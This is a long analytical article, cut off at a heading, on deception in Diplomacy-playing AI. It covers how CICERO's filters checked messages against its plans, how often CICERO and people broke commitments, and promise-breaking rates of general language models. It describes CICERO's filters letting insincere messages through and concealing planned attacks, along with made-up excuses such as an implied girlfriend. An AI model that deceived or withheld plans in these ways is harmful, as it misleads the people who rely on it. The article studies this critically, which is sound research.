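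CICERO had no step for warning a partner about a new plan. A separate network used the conversation and the state of the game to decide whether to write to each player, and Brown and colleagues say that it did not use the intents. They added a rule that made CICERO write to a player when its initial intent for the turn involved cooperating with them, but the rule did not respond to later changes in intent. England would go on relying on the old plan unless CICERO happened to write again, in which case the message would be based on the new one.

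The league's five-minute turns made the timing harder. CICERO needed 10 to 30 seconds to write a message, so the researchers gave each of the six conversations its own machine and used another to update the orders. A new message from England interrupted the machine writing to England, but a message from Russia did not, because that many interruptions in a busy turn might have kept CICERO from ever finishing a message. As a result, its messages could be slightly out of date. For example, one machine could still be confirming the move to Sweden after the orders machine had switched to Norway because of a message from Russia.

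If CICERO had fixed its plan at the start of the turn, it would have avoided these reversals, but negotiation would have been nearly useless. Brown and colleagues compared the orders CICERO submitted in the league with those it would have chosen before any talk. They counted coordinated supports, in which one player supports another's move and the other player actually makes it. The submitted orders produced an average of 2.6 per game, while the earlier orders would have produced about 2.1. Human players in the same games averaged 3.5, so changing its plans helped CICERO coordinate, but it still did so less well than people did.

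### No model of the relationship

Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that CICERO reasoned about dialogue only in terms of the current turn's orders and did not model how its messages might affect its relationships over the course of a game. A human player who considers attacking an ally also thinks about later turns, when the former ally may refuse every offer or seek revenge.

The network that estimated CICERO's expected score took in the board and the recent orders, but no messages. The researchers trained it on games that CICERO played against itself, and simulating conversations in all of them would have taken too much computation. The network learned something about alliances from the way people's orders tend to fit together, and the recent orders could show that Germany had just attacked England. But it could not distinguish an attack that England had expected from one that followed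 a promise of support. Its estimate of the value of a betrayal therefore did not account for the trust lost by breaking a promise.

CICERO could still react to lost trust. If England sent an angry message on the next turn, the anchor would change, and CICERO would expect less cooperation. The anchor could also make CICERO somewhat cautious about breaking promises, since people often keep theirs for the sake of the relationship. But the only direct penalty for breaking a promise was the small one in the final choice.

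The method in the published paper does not plan relationships with other players. It has no step that compares the points gained by a betrayal with the help that the betrayed player might have given later. Meta's announcement is more generous, saying that CICERO can work out that it will need a particular player's support later in the game and then devise a strategy to win that player's favour. CICERO did write messages that would win favour, because its language model had learned from people who court their allies. Its estimates of the score also reflected the value of future cooperation in general.

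## How did CICERO's filters catch bad messages before they were sent?

The expert ratings showed that the language model's messages did not always match the plan it was given. CICERO sent 5,277 messages in its 40 league games, about 130 a game, and Bakhtin and colleagues feared that a nonsensical one could make an ally stop trusting it. One mistake could also lead to more, because the model tended to imitate its own earlier messages.

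CICERO generated candidate messages and filtered them before sending any. Some filters checked for nonsense, one compared the message with CICERO's plan, and another estimated whether the message would hurt CICERO's position.

Some contradictory messages still got past the filters. In a game against one of the paper's authors, CICERO played Austria and asked Italy to move one army out of Venice and another in. Italy agreed. CICERO later wrote that it was "not a fan of the move to Venice" and asked whether Italy would hold there. When Italy replied that CICERO had suggested the move, CICERO answered, "In that case, we're all good!" Meta used this exchange in its announcement to show that the filters were not perfect.

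### Training classifiers to recognise nonsense

Most rejections came from 16 classifiers, which were networks trained to distinguish messages written by people from faulty ones. To get many faulty examples for training, Meta's researchers damaged human messages in ways that resembled the dialogue model's mistakes.

The simplest way to make bad examples for training the classifiers was to swap one name for another, turning "Move to Paris this turn" into "Move to Picardy this turn". Another method deleted up to three earlier messages from the conversation, so that a sensible reply looked like a non sequitur. For most of the classifiers, the researchers blanked out half the words in a message and had a weaker language model fill the gaps without seeing the board or the conversation. The results were often plausible but wrong. The researchers made extra examples with words such as "can't" and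 "won't", and with numbers, because the dialogue model often miscounted units or territories by one or two. They also had a weak model complete sentences like "I moved to the English Channel because...", since the dialogue model was poor at explaining its moves.

Each classifier estimated the probability that a candidate message was nonsense. CICERO discarded the message if any of the 16 estimates exceeded its classifier's cut-off. Bakhtin and colleagues report that the classifiers together caught 83% of the nonsense in a set of 362 messages that experts had labelled.

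The classifiers also discarded many good messages. The researchers set the cut-offs using 1,448 messages, of which experts had marked 348 as nonsense. The chosen settings caught 90% of the nonsense but rejected 63% of all messages, so they must have rejected about 600 of the 1,100 sensible ones. In the league games, the classifiers rejected 53% of what the dialogue model wrote.

Strict filters could have made CICERO dull, because a detailed proposal is more likely to contain a mistake than a message like "ok". Filtering reduced the median length of test messages by 7.3%, but by only 1.7% among messages of at least 30 characters. A separate rule blocked very short messages that opened a turn's conversation or followed another very short message.

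It is unclear whether the classifiers improved CICERO's results. Against six copies of the agent that imitated humans, CICERO averaged 35.8% of the points without the classifiers and 32.0% with them. As in the test without intents, an agent did better against these opponents mainly by sending more messages, so the comparison gives little evidence of how people would have reacted to the nonsense that the classifiers would have blocked.

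CICERO also had a list of about 100 forbidden words and phrases, such as "timezone" and "previous game", to stop it from making up a life outside the game. The list had gaps. *AI Deception*, a survey discussed in the online critique *We need to talk about Cicero*, describes CICERO excusing an absence by implying it had a girlfriend. Comparing the message with CICERO's planned orders could not have exposed this claim either.

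### Comparing a message with the plan

The intent-correspondence filter looked for insincere messages. It relied on a network that predicts a player's orders from the board and the conversation. The network estimated how likely CICERO's planned orders were before the candidate message and how likely they would be if CICERO sent it. The filter then used the difference:

$$\Delta = P(a \mid s, D, m) - P(a \mid s, D)$$

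Here $a$ is the set of orders CICERO plans to give this turn, $s$ is the state of the game, $D$ is the conversation so far, and $m$ is the candidate message. CICERO discarded the message if $\Delta$ was below −0.005, meaning that the message lowered the probability of those orders by more than half a percentage point.

Suppose CICERO is playing Germany and plans to attack Norway, and the network gives CICERO's exact orders a probability of 12%. The message "I'm going to Sweden" lowers that probability to 2%, so CICERO discards it. "Good luck against Russia!" might lower the probability to 11%, because people seldom wish a player luck just before attacking them. CICERO discards that message too, although it contains no false statement about Germany's moves. A question about Turkey that lowers the probability only to 11.8% passes the filter.

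To choose the cut-off, Meta's researchers used 1,013 messages from five games that an early version of CICERO had played against people. Annotators had found that 20 of them contradicted the intent. The filter caught 65% of these (about 13) and rejected 24% of the other 993 (about 240).

| | Rejected | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contradicted the plan | 13 | 7 | 20 |
| Did not contradict it | 238 | 755 | 993 |
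| Total | 251 | 762 | 1,013 |

The filter's precision, the share of its rejections that were correct, was 13 out of 251, or about 5%. For every contradiction it caught, it discarded about 18 messages that did not contradict the plan. The main article gives the 24% as a share of all messages, instead of only the messages that did not contradict the plan, but this barely changes the result.

Precision was low partly because only 2% of the messages contradicted the plan. With so few contradictions, even a moderate rate of false alarms produced far more wrong rejections than right ones. The measure was also rough. It would rate a randomly chosen contradictory message as more suspicious than a randomly chosen other message 78% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

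Discarding a good message usually does less harm than sending a contradictory one, because the dialogue model can write another. A Diplomacy expert who reviewed five games that CICERO played against itself judged that most of the rejected messages were not clear contradictions. According to Bakhtin and colleagues, the expert described the rejected material as either bad dialogue or "generic waffle" and thought the filter improved the conversation overall. The expert found no case in which the filter had blocked a contradiction that would have helped CICERO, so the filter does not seem to have prevented any useful lies.

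In the table, filtering lowers the share of contradictory messages from 2.0% to 0.9%. At the filtered rate, CICERO would have sent about 48 contradictory messages in the league, or slightly more than one a game. This estimate is rough because the final version of CICERO may have made fewer mistakes and, with only 20 examples, the true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 43% to 82%. The researchers also chose the cut-off using these same examples, which tends to make a filter look better than it is. In the league games, the filter rejected 18.78% of the messages the dialogue model generated.

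### What the comparison could not detect

A vague message may barely change the prediction. If Germany answers England's proposal with "Sounds interesting, let me think", England may expect cooperation, but the probability of an attack might fall too little to trigger the filter. If CICERO says nothing about its fleet, the filter has no statement to compare with the plan. *Notes on Meta's Diplomacy-Playing AI*, an online commentary, points out that CICERO could stay silent, or talk to a player while leaving out part of its plan.

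The filter also tested only CICERO's own orders for the current turn, not promises about next year or requests about the recipient's moves. The Venice contradiction concerned Italy's armies, so CICERO could have contradicted itself without making its own planned orders any less likely. CICERO relied mainly on the nonsense classifiers to catch that mistake, and most of them had the earlier messages as input.

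If the cut-off worked exactly as described, it could also miss messages when the planned move already looked unlikely, because a move with a probability of 0.4% cannot become half a percentage point less likely. For example, CICERO might sincerely promise to go to Sweden and then decide to go to Norway instead. The first promise may already have made the move to Norway look so unlikely that repeating the promise would not trigger the filter, even though it would now be insincere. Twelve of the 16 nonsense classifiers received the intent as input, so they may have caught some of these messages, but the researchers did not report how often they did.

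The filters did not catch the original promise because it matched CICERO's plan when CICERO sent it, and CICERO did not recheck old messages when its plan changed. *We need to talk about Cicero* argues that matching the plan only at the moment of sending is hardly consistency.

That critique discusses a game in which CICERO, as France, agreed with Germany to attack the North Sea and then offered to support England there. *AI Deception* (2023) calls this premeditated. If so, the offer to England was insincere and the filter missed it. *We need to talk about Cicero* accepts that CICERO's plan could technically have changed between messages, which would mean the filter missed nothing, but considers this an absurd way to think about deception.

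### Keeping an attack secret

An honest message can also be a strategic mistake. If Germany tells England that it plans to attack Norway, England can defend Norway. Bakhtin and colleagues compare this with rock-paper-scissors, where a player who truthfully announces rock will lose to paper. They call such disclosures information leaks. CICERO was prone to leaks because its dialogue model received the whole plan, including any attack on the player it was writing to.

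The value-based filter was meant to stop the worst leaks. CICERO generated eight candidate messages. For each one, it added the message to the conversation, updated the anchor policy, and ran piKL, its planning algorithm, to predict the recipient's orders. The message's value was the score CICERO could expect from its own planned orders if the recipient played the predicted ones.

Suppose that attacking Norway gives Germany an expected score of 0.17 if England leaves it undefended and 0.15 if England defends it. A message announcing the attack might raise the chance that England defends Norway to 90%, which would make Germany's expected score 0.152. If Germany asked about Russia instead, that chance might stay at 30%, and the expected score would be 0.164.

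CICERO used the filter only when the choice of message seemed important, meaning that the best and worst candidates differed in expected score by at least 0.007, about 5% of an average player's share, or by a factor of at least 1.1. The gap in the example is 0.012, so the filter would apply. When the filter applied, CICERO dropped the three lowest-valued messages and picked at random from the other five. The researchers set the thresholds so that the filter would apply about 15% of the time. It therefore removed only about 6% of all candidates, far fewer than the nonsense classifiers did.

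The researchers measured a message's effect only by the orders it would lead the recipient to choose. A network trained to predict scores directly from messages might have learned that winners write confidently, and then favored confident messages even where confidence made no difference. Running piKL also kept CICERO from overvaluing requests that the recipient would never grant. The prediction assumed that the recipient did not know CICERO's actual plan, because otherwise even a message that kept the plan secret would have appeared to reveal it.

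To test the filter, Diplomacy experts compared accepted and rejected messages in 127 situations where it applied. When they had a preference, they chose the accepted message 62% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The published simulations don't include a version of CICERO with only this filter removed, so they don't show how many points it gained.

Andrew Goff, the expert player on the team, doubted that leaks mattered much. He told Vice that as CICERO became more truthful, it revealed more of its attacks to their victims but performed better. He argued that a player who hears about an attack from the attacker cannot tell whether to believe it, and that being open about attacks makes later promises of peace easier to believe. Goff gave no figures, but if he is right, the filter's estimates had a weakness, because they included the immediate harm to CICERO of warning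 a victim but not the trust it might gain by being frank.

### Was the result honest?

The two filters usually work well together when CICERO plans to cooperate. If it plans to support Germany into Sweden, a clear offer makes its real orders seem more likely and helps Germany choose the matching move, so neither filter should reject the message.

When CICERO plans to attack the recipient, the value-based filter tends to reject a warning, because the recipient would defend, while the intent-correspondence filter tends to reject a false promise of peace, because such a promise makes the attack seem less likely. The messages most likely to pass both filters say little about the attack, such as a question about another part of the board. CICERO may also send nothing. The value-based filter always left five of the eight candidates, but the other filters could reject those too.

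CICERO was not designed to write lies, but its value-based filter could make an accidental one more likely to be sent, because the filter did not check whether a message was true. In the Norway example, a false promise to go to Sweden might lower the chance of a defence to 10%, giving the message a value of 0.168, higher than that of either of the other two messages. If the dialogue model wrote such a promise by mistake as one of eight candidates, a random choice without the filter would send it 12.5% of the time. The filter might remove three of the more honest candidates, leaving five and raising the chance to 20% unless another filter caught the lie.

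Choosing the highest-valued message every time would have made this problem worse. Bakhtin and colleagues say they dropped only the lowest-valued messages to avoid major blunders without restricting the dialogue too much. *Notes on Meta's Diplomacy-Playing AI* quotes Adam Lerer, another member of the team, giving a related reason for not using deception: CICERO was not very good at judging how much a lie would damage later cooperation.

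Selective silence can mislead, although withholding a plan is different from stating a false one and players do not normally expect their enemies to announce attacks. Wongkamjan and colleagues note that some top players deliberately deceive others without saying anything untrue. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026), which proposes a way to classify research on deceptive systems, describes the value-based filter as a way to conceal hostile plans. It counts CICERO as deceptive because of what its messages led people to believe, even though its designers aimed for honesty.

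The value-based filter is hardest to defend when CICERO has already made a promise. If CICERO is playing Germany and has never discussed Norway with England, keeping quiet about an attack there only denies England a warning. If it has promised to go to Sweden and then changes its plan, silence leaves England relying on a promise that no longer matches the plan. The message "Sorry, I'm going to Norway after all" would pass the intent-correspondence filter because it matches the new plan. But it would also let England defend Norway, so the value-based filter would probably rank it among the worst candidates and discard it.

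## How often did CICERO break its word in games with people?

CICERO's filters could stop some false promises, but they couldn't keep CICERO from breaking a sincere promise after its plan changed. Wongkamjan and colleagues ran 24 games between CICERO and people to measure how often CICERO's orders departed from its promises. They found a broken commitment in 0.76% of CICERO's messages to people, and in 1.5% of people's messages to one another. Yet people suspected CICERO of lying twice as often as they suspected each other.

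Both rates come from an automatic detector that makes many mistakes. They are also calculated per message, which favours players who write a lot, and CICERO writes far more than people do.

### The 24 games

Two to four people played in each game, and copies of CICERO took the other seats. Across the 24 games, people held 69 seats and CICERO held 99. The researchers recruited players from Diplomacy forums and paid them at least $70 for a game of about three hours. Each turn lasted ten minutes, and games usually ended after 14 turns of movement. CICERO won 20 of the games.

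Unlike the people in Meta's league, these players knew they were facing a machine. They didn't know which powers it controlled, and they recorded their guesses. They also labelled every message they sent as true, a lie or neutral, and every message they received as true or a lie. The method comes from *It Takes Two to Lie*, a 2020 study in which Diplomacy players labelled messages as they sent and received them. In the CICERO games, players could label anything they felt was deceptive as a lie, including hedging about an alliance.

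Players sent 27,665 messages in the games, of which CICERO wrote 20,270. CICERO averaged about 205 messages per seat, and humans averaged about 107. The researchers recorded plans before the conversations but used them only to detect persuasion, not broken commitments.

### Turning a message into an order

A program cannot look up a message such as "I will support you there" in a list of orders, so the researchers first converted each message into an abstract meaning representation (AMR), a graph that records who does what and leaves out the grammar. For "I'm moving Sweden to Norway", the graph links the concept of moving to the mover, the starting point and the destination. Sentences with the same meaning but different wording should have much the same graph.

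Trained annotators wrote such graphs for 8,878 utterances from the games in *It Takes Two to Lie*. They left 4,412 graphs empty because the utterances expressed no intended move, as in "Lemme think about your idea". Of the rest, only 598 were complete. The other 3,868 lacked details such as the type of unit, its location or what the player was agreeing to. Players leave these details out because they can see the map. When England tells Germany "I will support you there", annotators need to know who is writing and where the units are to tell that England's fleet in Norway will support Germany's fleet into Sweden.

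The researchers used these examples to train a parser, a network that turns a message into a graph. They scored it by how closely its graphs matched the human ones, where 100 is a perfect match. A general-purpose parser scored 22.8, and training on Diplomacy messages raised this to 61.9. Adding each message's sender and recipient to the input, and replacing pronouns and some abbreviations with full names, raised the score to 66.6, which still leaves many errors in the graphs.

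The test itself is simple. Suppose player $i$ announces an action $a$ to another player, and let $O_i$ be the set of orders that player $i$ finally submits. Then

$$\mathrm{broken}(a, O_i) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } a \in O_i \\ 1 & \text{if } a \notin O_i \end{cases}$$

A value of 1 means a broken commitment.

In one game, Germany told England that it would try to move to the English Channel, and that this might help England hold London. England, a human player, replied, "Yeah I am holding London." The announced action is for the army in London to hold, written A LON H in the game's notation. But England's final orders sent that army to Edinburgh. They don't include A LON H, so the formula gives 1.

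England had labelled the message as true when sending it. The most likely explanation is that England changed its plan and did not correct the message. But England may have meant only that it would keep London out of enemy hands, which is how Germany had just used the word "hold". In that case England never promised a particular order, and the detector raised a false alarm.

### The counts

The table combines the detector's results with the players' own labels. CICERO did not label messages, so some cells are empty.

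| Sender and recipient | Messages | Broken commitments | Recipient suspected a lie | Sender admitted a lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CICERO to people | 6,960 | 53 (0.76%) | 1,005 (14.4%) | – |
| CICERO to CICERO | 13,319 | 77 (0.58%) | – | – |
| People to CICERO | 5,151 | 63 (1.2%) | – | 273 (5.3%) |
| People to people | 2,276 | 35 (1.5%) | 162 (7.1%) | 45 (2.0%) |

Three of these percentages differ from the published ones. Wongkamjan and colleagues give the rate between copies of CICERO as 0.57%, but their counts come to 0.58%. They also give the rates of admitted lies as 3.7% to CICERO and 0.6% to other people, because they divide both counts of lies by all the messages that people sent. Dividing each count by the messages sent to that kind of recipient shows that people lied to CICERO two to three times as often as to each other, rather than the six times implied by the published percentages.

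CICERO broke its word at a slightly higher rate with people than with copies of itself, but a difference of this size could easily be chance. The difference between CICERO and people is less likely to be chance. If we treat every message as independent, people broke commitments to each other at between 1.3 and 3.1 times the rate at which CICERO broke commitments to people. The true uncertainty is larger because messages from the same player in the same game are not independent.

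### Errors in the detector

To check the detector, experts read 4,792 of the messages and judged 28 to be lies. The detector had flagged 39 messages, including 20 of the 28 lies. Its precision was 20 out of 39, or 0.51, and its recall, the share of the experts' lies that it caught, was 20 out of 28, or 0.71. With so few flags, the true precision could plausibly be from 0.36 to 0.66.

Many false alarms came from the parser. In one exchange, Turkey offered to join Italy if Italy retreated from Serbia to Budapest, and Italy answered, "I will do that if Serbia gets dislodged". The parser read this as a promise to move to Serbia. It also sometimes output a made-up move when a player had written only "Sure".

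Errors like these do not by themselves remove the difference between CICERO and people. If the detector had the same precision and recall for both, the corrected rates would be about 0.55% for CICERO's messages to people and 1.1% for people's messages to each other, still a ratio of two to one. The detector wrongly flagged 0.4% of the messages that the experts did not consider lies (19 of 4,764). If instead false alarms were equally common in everyone's honest messages, correcting for them would widen the ratio to about three to one.

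The difference would disappear if the parser were much less accurate on people's messages than on CICERO's. With equal recall, a precision of 0.36 for people's messages and 0.72 for CICERO's would be enough. The researchers did not report the parser's errors separately for people and CICERO, so this remains possible.

The experts' labels provide a rough check that does not depend on the parser. In another comparison, using four of the games, the experts judged 16 of 1,611 human messages to be lies. If the 4,792 messages came from the same four games, as their number suggests, the other 12 lies were among CICERO's 3,181 messages. The rates would then be 1.0% for people and 0.4% for CICERO, a difference in the same direction as the detector found.

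### Messages or promises?

The rate of broken promises per message is a poor measure of reliability, because messages without promises lower it. If people made a checkable promise in 20% of their messages and CICERO in 10%, rates of 1.5% per message for people and 0.76% for CICERO would mean that each broke about 7.5% of its promises. The researchers did not report how many messages contained a promise, so nobody can calculate the actual share of promises broken from the published counts.

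The conversations between people and CICERO allow a different comparison, because both sides had the same partners for the same number of turns. In these conversations, CICERO broke 53 commitments and people broke 63, a difference that could easily be due to chance. CICERO broke fewer commitments per message largely because it sent more messages, 6,960 compared with people's 5,151.

We can also count broken commitments by partner. With two to four people in each game, there were between 262 and 282 pairings of a person with CICERO, and between 66 and 76 pairings of two people. A person would therefore see about one broken commitment per game for every five CICERO partners, and one for every four human partners. This count is also imperfect, because some players are eliminated early and have less time to break promises.

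The researchers used the same parser to find attempts at persuasion, in which one player suggests a move to another. These made up around 8% of messages from both people and CICERO, which suggests that CICERO's messages were not unusually empty. If promises were also about equally common in both, the rates per message are a fair comparison, but a player can suggest many moves without promising any.

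The evidence therefore does not suggest that CICERO broke its word more often than people did. It may have done so half as often, or about equally often, depending on how many promises each side made.

*Cooperate to Compete* (2026), a study of negotiation in another conquest game, reports that people followed through on 65.4% of their deals. Their failure rate was more than 20 times that of the people who played CICERO, but the two rates aren't directly comparable because one counts deals and the other counts messages. Studies of general language models in Diplomacy also count promises instead of messages.

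### Promises the detector could not see

The formula works only for specific moves. In one game, CICERO, playing Turkey, proposed an alliance to the human playing Italy, who lied and replied "Of course!" The detector recorded nothing because it had no specific move to check.

Lies like this are common among people. In the 12 games of *It Takes Two to Lie*, players labelled 842 of 17,289 messages as lies, close to 5%. *Should I Trust You?* (Wongkamjan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) sorted these lies and found that only 286 were about moves. The others included false excuses and pretended loyalty. The paper then tested a new lie detector that also used AMR, and it missed 61 of the 80 lies in its test set. In 41 of those 61, the message contained no proposal that the parser could extract. Correcting the parser's mistakes by hand in the other 20 raised recall only from 0.24 to 0.30, so a better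 parser would not have solved the problem.

The detector in the CICERO games also looked back only one message. In another exchange, France and Germany talked at length about their moves and agreed to keep their border, including Ruhr, free of units. Germany then moved into Ruhr. A program would have to track the agreement through the whole conversation to recognise that Germany had broken it.

These gaps make all the rates too low, but they may not affect people and CICERO equally. Players admitted to 318 lies in the 24 games, while the detector found only 98 broken commitments in their messages. The two measures hardly overlap. In the four games that the experts checked, players had labelled 75 messages as lies, and the experts agreed that three of them were. The experts also found 13 lies that the senders had not labelled, some of which were probably honest promises that the player later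 broke. CICERO's messages have no such labels, so the games cannot show whether it misled people less often in ways that did not involve moves.

Later work by the same team does not establish how often CICERO broke its word. The 2025 detector used other games. *Personalized Help for Optimizing Low-Skilled Users' Strategy* (Gu, Wongkamjan and colleagues, 2024) covers 12 more games with CICERO in the same format, but it examines CICERO's value as an adviser. It reports how often players took CICERO's advice but gives no rate of broken commitments.

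### Why did people suspect CICERO more?

People thought that 14.4% of CICERO's messages were lies, compared with 7.1% of other people's. In a survey after the games, people agreed in 19 of 42 responses that human players had communicated transparently, but in only 7 of 42 that the AI players had.

Broken commitments cannot explain the difference. The detector found 53 broken commitments in CICERO's messages to people, and people suspected 1,005 of CICERO's messages. Even if they had suspected every message that broke a commitment, those messages would make up about 5% of the ones they suspected.

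Recipients were also poor judges of lies in general. Among messages between people, recipients suspected 162 of being lies and senders admitted that 45 were, but only five were both suspected and admitted. Choosing 162 messages at random would have caught about three of the admitted lies. In the four games checked by experts, recipients suspected 289 messages, and the experts considered five of them lies. Suspicions are therefore better evidence of how recipients reacted to messages than of whether the messages were false.

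Players may have been suspicious simply because they distrusted a machine. They lied to CICERO more often than to people, and Wongkamjan and colleagues suggest that they thought it would not hold a grudge. But distrust of machines could explain the suspicions only if players knew which opponents were machines. By the end of a game, their guesses had an F-score of 0.81, a measure that combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1. CICERO held most of the seats, so in a game with three people, a player who called all six opponents machines would score 0.80. The recorded guesses could provide a better test. If distrust of machines is the cause, people should suspect a message more often when they believe CICERO sent it, even when the sender is human. The researchers did not publish this comparison.

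CICERO's messages may also have seemed false because they made little sense. In an interview with Lee (2024) in *Deception, Persuasion, and AI*, Jonathan May, one of the researchers, said, "If you pay attention to what it's saying over the game, it's garbage." May added that the messages did not reflect what CICERO was doing. If he meant that CICERO constantly broke promises, this would be hard to reconcile with a rate of 0.76%. He was probably complaining that messages were vague, contradicted earlier ones or had little to do with the game. Experts could test this explanation by rating a sample of messages for coherence, without knowing who wrote them, and checking whether people suspected the incoherent ones more often.

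Some of CICERO's false statements were excuses. According to Markus Zijlstra, whose account Dharna and colleagues collected, CICERO could apologize for missing an ally's message and falsely claim that it would otherwise have changed its orders. The CICERO-based adviser in Gu and colleagues' games produced similar excuses. After a human playing Italy took Warsaw from Russia, the adviser suggested telling Russia, "I thought you were lying", but the player ignored the advice. Searching the 24 games for such excuses would show whether they drew more suspicion than other messages.

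CICERO usually won, and people may come to distrust whoever is beating them. Players labelled each message before they saw that turn's orders, so an attack could affect only their later judgments. Researchers could use the game records to check whether players grew more suspicious of a sender after that sender attacked, and whether suspicion rose as much for human attackers as for CICERO.

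## How often do general language models keep their promises in Diplomacy?

A planner chose CICERO's moves, and filters caught some of the messages that contradicted them. General-purpose language models play Diplomacy without either, and they often break their promises. In *Democratizing Diplomacy*, four such models broke between 35.2% and 51.2% of their promises, as judged by a language model. These rates are not comparable with CICERO's 0.76%, which is a share of all its messages rather than of its promises. The four models' rates may also depend heavily on the software they used to play.

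### How the models played

The researchers built a harness, a program that describes the game to a language model in text and collects its messages and orders. For each unit, the description lists the neighbouring regions, the nearest foreign units and the nearest supply centres the model doesn't control. The model also receives its current goals, its rating of every other power on a scale from enemy to ally, and a private diary of its earlier notes.

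Each turn has three rounds of negotiation, in which all the models send messages at the same time, either to one player or to everyone. Each model then summarises the talks for itself and writes its orders. If a model takes more than 30 seconds or gives an invalid order, the harness repeats the request. If that fails too, the unit holds.

Duffy and colleagues always had the model they were testing play France. Mistral's 24-billion-parameter Devstral-Small played the other six powers, and games could last until 1925. To study promises, they used eight games each by Google's Gemini-2.5-Flash, Alibaba's Qwen3, Moonshot AI's Kimi-K2 and Mistral's Mistral-Small. All four date from 2025, so the results are a poor guide to the best models of late 2026.

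### How the judges counted promises

One copy of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, identified the promises in France's messages and sorted them into four types. Defence covers non-aggression pacts and promises of protection. Neutrality means staying out of a conflict, offence means joining an attack, and support means helping another player's units. When the model found several possible promises, the researchers used the one it identified with the most confidence. A second copy of GPT-4o then compared each promise with France's next orders to decide whether France had kept it.

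The first judge's instructions define promises broadly, to include conditional offers and proposals that begin "Let's" or "We should". Suppose France tells England, "If you move to Belgium, I'll support you from Burgundy", and England replies that it would rather go to Norway. France then has no reason to give the support. But the second judge's instructions tell it to look at the sender's actions and consider whether the sender failed to provide promised support, so it might count a broken promise. It might also count a promise about next year as broken, because it sees only the next set of orders.

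To check the method, the researchers had three judges label the same 50 messages. The judges agreed 84% of the time, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.5. Kappa compares the agreement with what chance would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement, and $p_e$ is the agreement we would expect if the judges had assigned labels at random, using each label as often as they actually did. With $p_o = 0.84$ and $\kappa = 0.5$, $p_e$ is 0.68, so the judges would have agreed on about two-thirds of the messages by chance. Their actual agreement was halfway between that level and perfect agreement.

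All three judges were GPT-4o, with different settings for how much its answers vary. They could easily make the same mistakes, and the researchers report no comparison with human labels. *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (Li, Ng and colleagues, 2025) makes such a comparison for a related task. Three experts and several models labelled 128 messages from human games for tactics such as apologies, compliments and talk about moves. The models' labels matched the experts' well for apologies and compliments but less well for talk about moves, which a judge of promises also has to recognise.

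Random errors by the second judge would pull every rate towards 50%, which would tend to hide differences between models. If it misjudged 9% of kept promises and 9% of broken ones, a true rate of 2% would appear as about 11%, and a true rate of 84% as about 78%. Systematic errors are more worrying, because a judge that often mistook declined offers for broken promises would make all the models look less reliable than they were.

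### What the models promised and what they broke

The first table shows how each model's promises divided among the four types, in per cent.

| Model | Defence | Neutrality | Offence | Support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 14.7 | 41.8 | 25.2 | 18.3 |
| Qwen3 | 7.9 | 48.8 | 25.6 | 17.7 |
| Mistral-Small | 27.8 | 31.9 | 5.4 | 35.0 |
| Kimi-K2 | 13.3 | 30.4 | 47.9 | 8.4 |

The second shows the percentage of each type that the model broke. Its last column combines the two tables into an overall rate.

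| Model | Defence | Neutrality | Offence | Support | All types |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 18.9 | 10.4 | 59.8 | 65.8 | 34.2 |
| Qwen3 | 34.1 | 25.3 | 62.3 | 74.4 | 44.2 |
| Mistral-Small | 28.7 | 23.2 | 78.1 | 76.0 | 46.2 |
| Kimi-K2 | 49.3 | 29.9 | 61.6 | 71.8 | 51.2 |

The combined rate for Gemini-2.5-Flash is slightly below the published 35.2%, probably because the researchers averaged the rates of the eight games instead of pooling all the promises.

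Every model broke most of its promises to attack or to give support. Kimi-K2 also made far more promises to attack than the others did, so its high overall rate might reflect what it promised more than how well it followed through. We can check this by giving Kimi-K2 the same mix of promises as Gemini-2.5-Flash while keeping its own rates of breaking them:

$$0.147 \times 49.3 + 0.418 \times 29.9 + 0.252 \times 61.6 + 0.183 \times 71.8 \approx 48.4$$

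With Gemini-2.5-Flash's mix of promises, Kimi-K2 would still have broken about 48% of its promises. The mix therefore accounts for only about three of the 17 points between the two models, and follow-through accounts for the other 14. The split changes somewhat if we reverse the calculation. With Kimi-K2's mix, Gemini-2.5-Flash's rate of broken promises would rise from 34.2% to 39.8%, which leaves about 11 points for follow-through, still most of the difference.

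Nearly all of those 14 points come from promises of defence and neutrality, which Kimi-K2 broke much more often than the other model. The two models broke promises to attack at almost the same rate, and their rates for support differ by only six points.

The researchers do not say how many promises they counted, so we can't calculate margins of error. Some of the percentages may be based on very few cases. If Mistral-Small made 400 promises in its eight games, only about 22 would be promises to attack, and the figure of 78.1% would have a margin of error of about 17 points either way. The rates also varied widely from game to game for every model except Kimi-K2.

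### Did the models break promises strategically?

Duffy and colleagues suggest that the models had some grasp of how keeping a promise could hurt them strategically. In their interpretation, the models made promises that were easy to keep, such as staying neutral, and broke those that would have limited their freedom most.

The promises don't fit this reading very well. Mistral-Small promised support more than anything else, and almost half of Kimi-K2's promises were to attack, yet both models usually broke those promises. Support is also unlikely to be the most restrictive promise. It commits one unit for one turn, while a promise to leave Italy alone restricts every unit that could reach Italy.

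The same pattern could appear without any strategy, because more orders will keep a promise not to do something than a promise to do something specific. Suppose France forgets its messages and picks each unit's order at random from ten sensible ones. If it has promised England one particular support, it will break that promise 90% of the time. If it has promised not to attack Italy, and two of its units each have one order in ten that would do so, it will break that promise only 19% of the time.

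The real models gave promised support between a quarter and a third of the time. This is probably better than chance, which suggests that their messages had some connection with their orders. Researchers could estimate the chance rate by checking each promise against orders from a similar position in another game. If the models kept their promises only slightly more often than that rate, there would be little promise-keeping to explain, whether strategic or not.

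The models also broke more promises to their immediate neighbours, whom the researchers describe as natural early allies and later competitors. That could be calculated betrayal, but France also has many more chances to attack a neighbour than to attack a distant power. It can hardly reach Turkey early in the game, for example, so it would keep a promise of peace with Turkey without trying.

The difference in defence and neutrality promises is the best evidence that models break some promises deliberately. Kimi-K2 broke 49.3% of its defence promises and Gemini-2.5-Flash only 18.9%. Difficulty writing orders is a poor explanation for this gap, because leaving a neighbour alone doesn't require a difficult order. Kimi-K2 may have broken more promises deliberately, but it may also have attacked more often in general and taken less account of its earlier messages, which would produce the same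 difference.

The second judge also had to classify each broken promise by whether France acted strategically, opportunistically, under pressure or chaotically. The published results don't include these labels, which would be weak evidence anyway because the judge's instructions include only the promise and the orders, not the model's private notes.

### How the harness could cause broken promises

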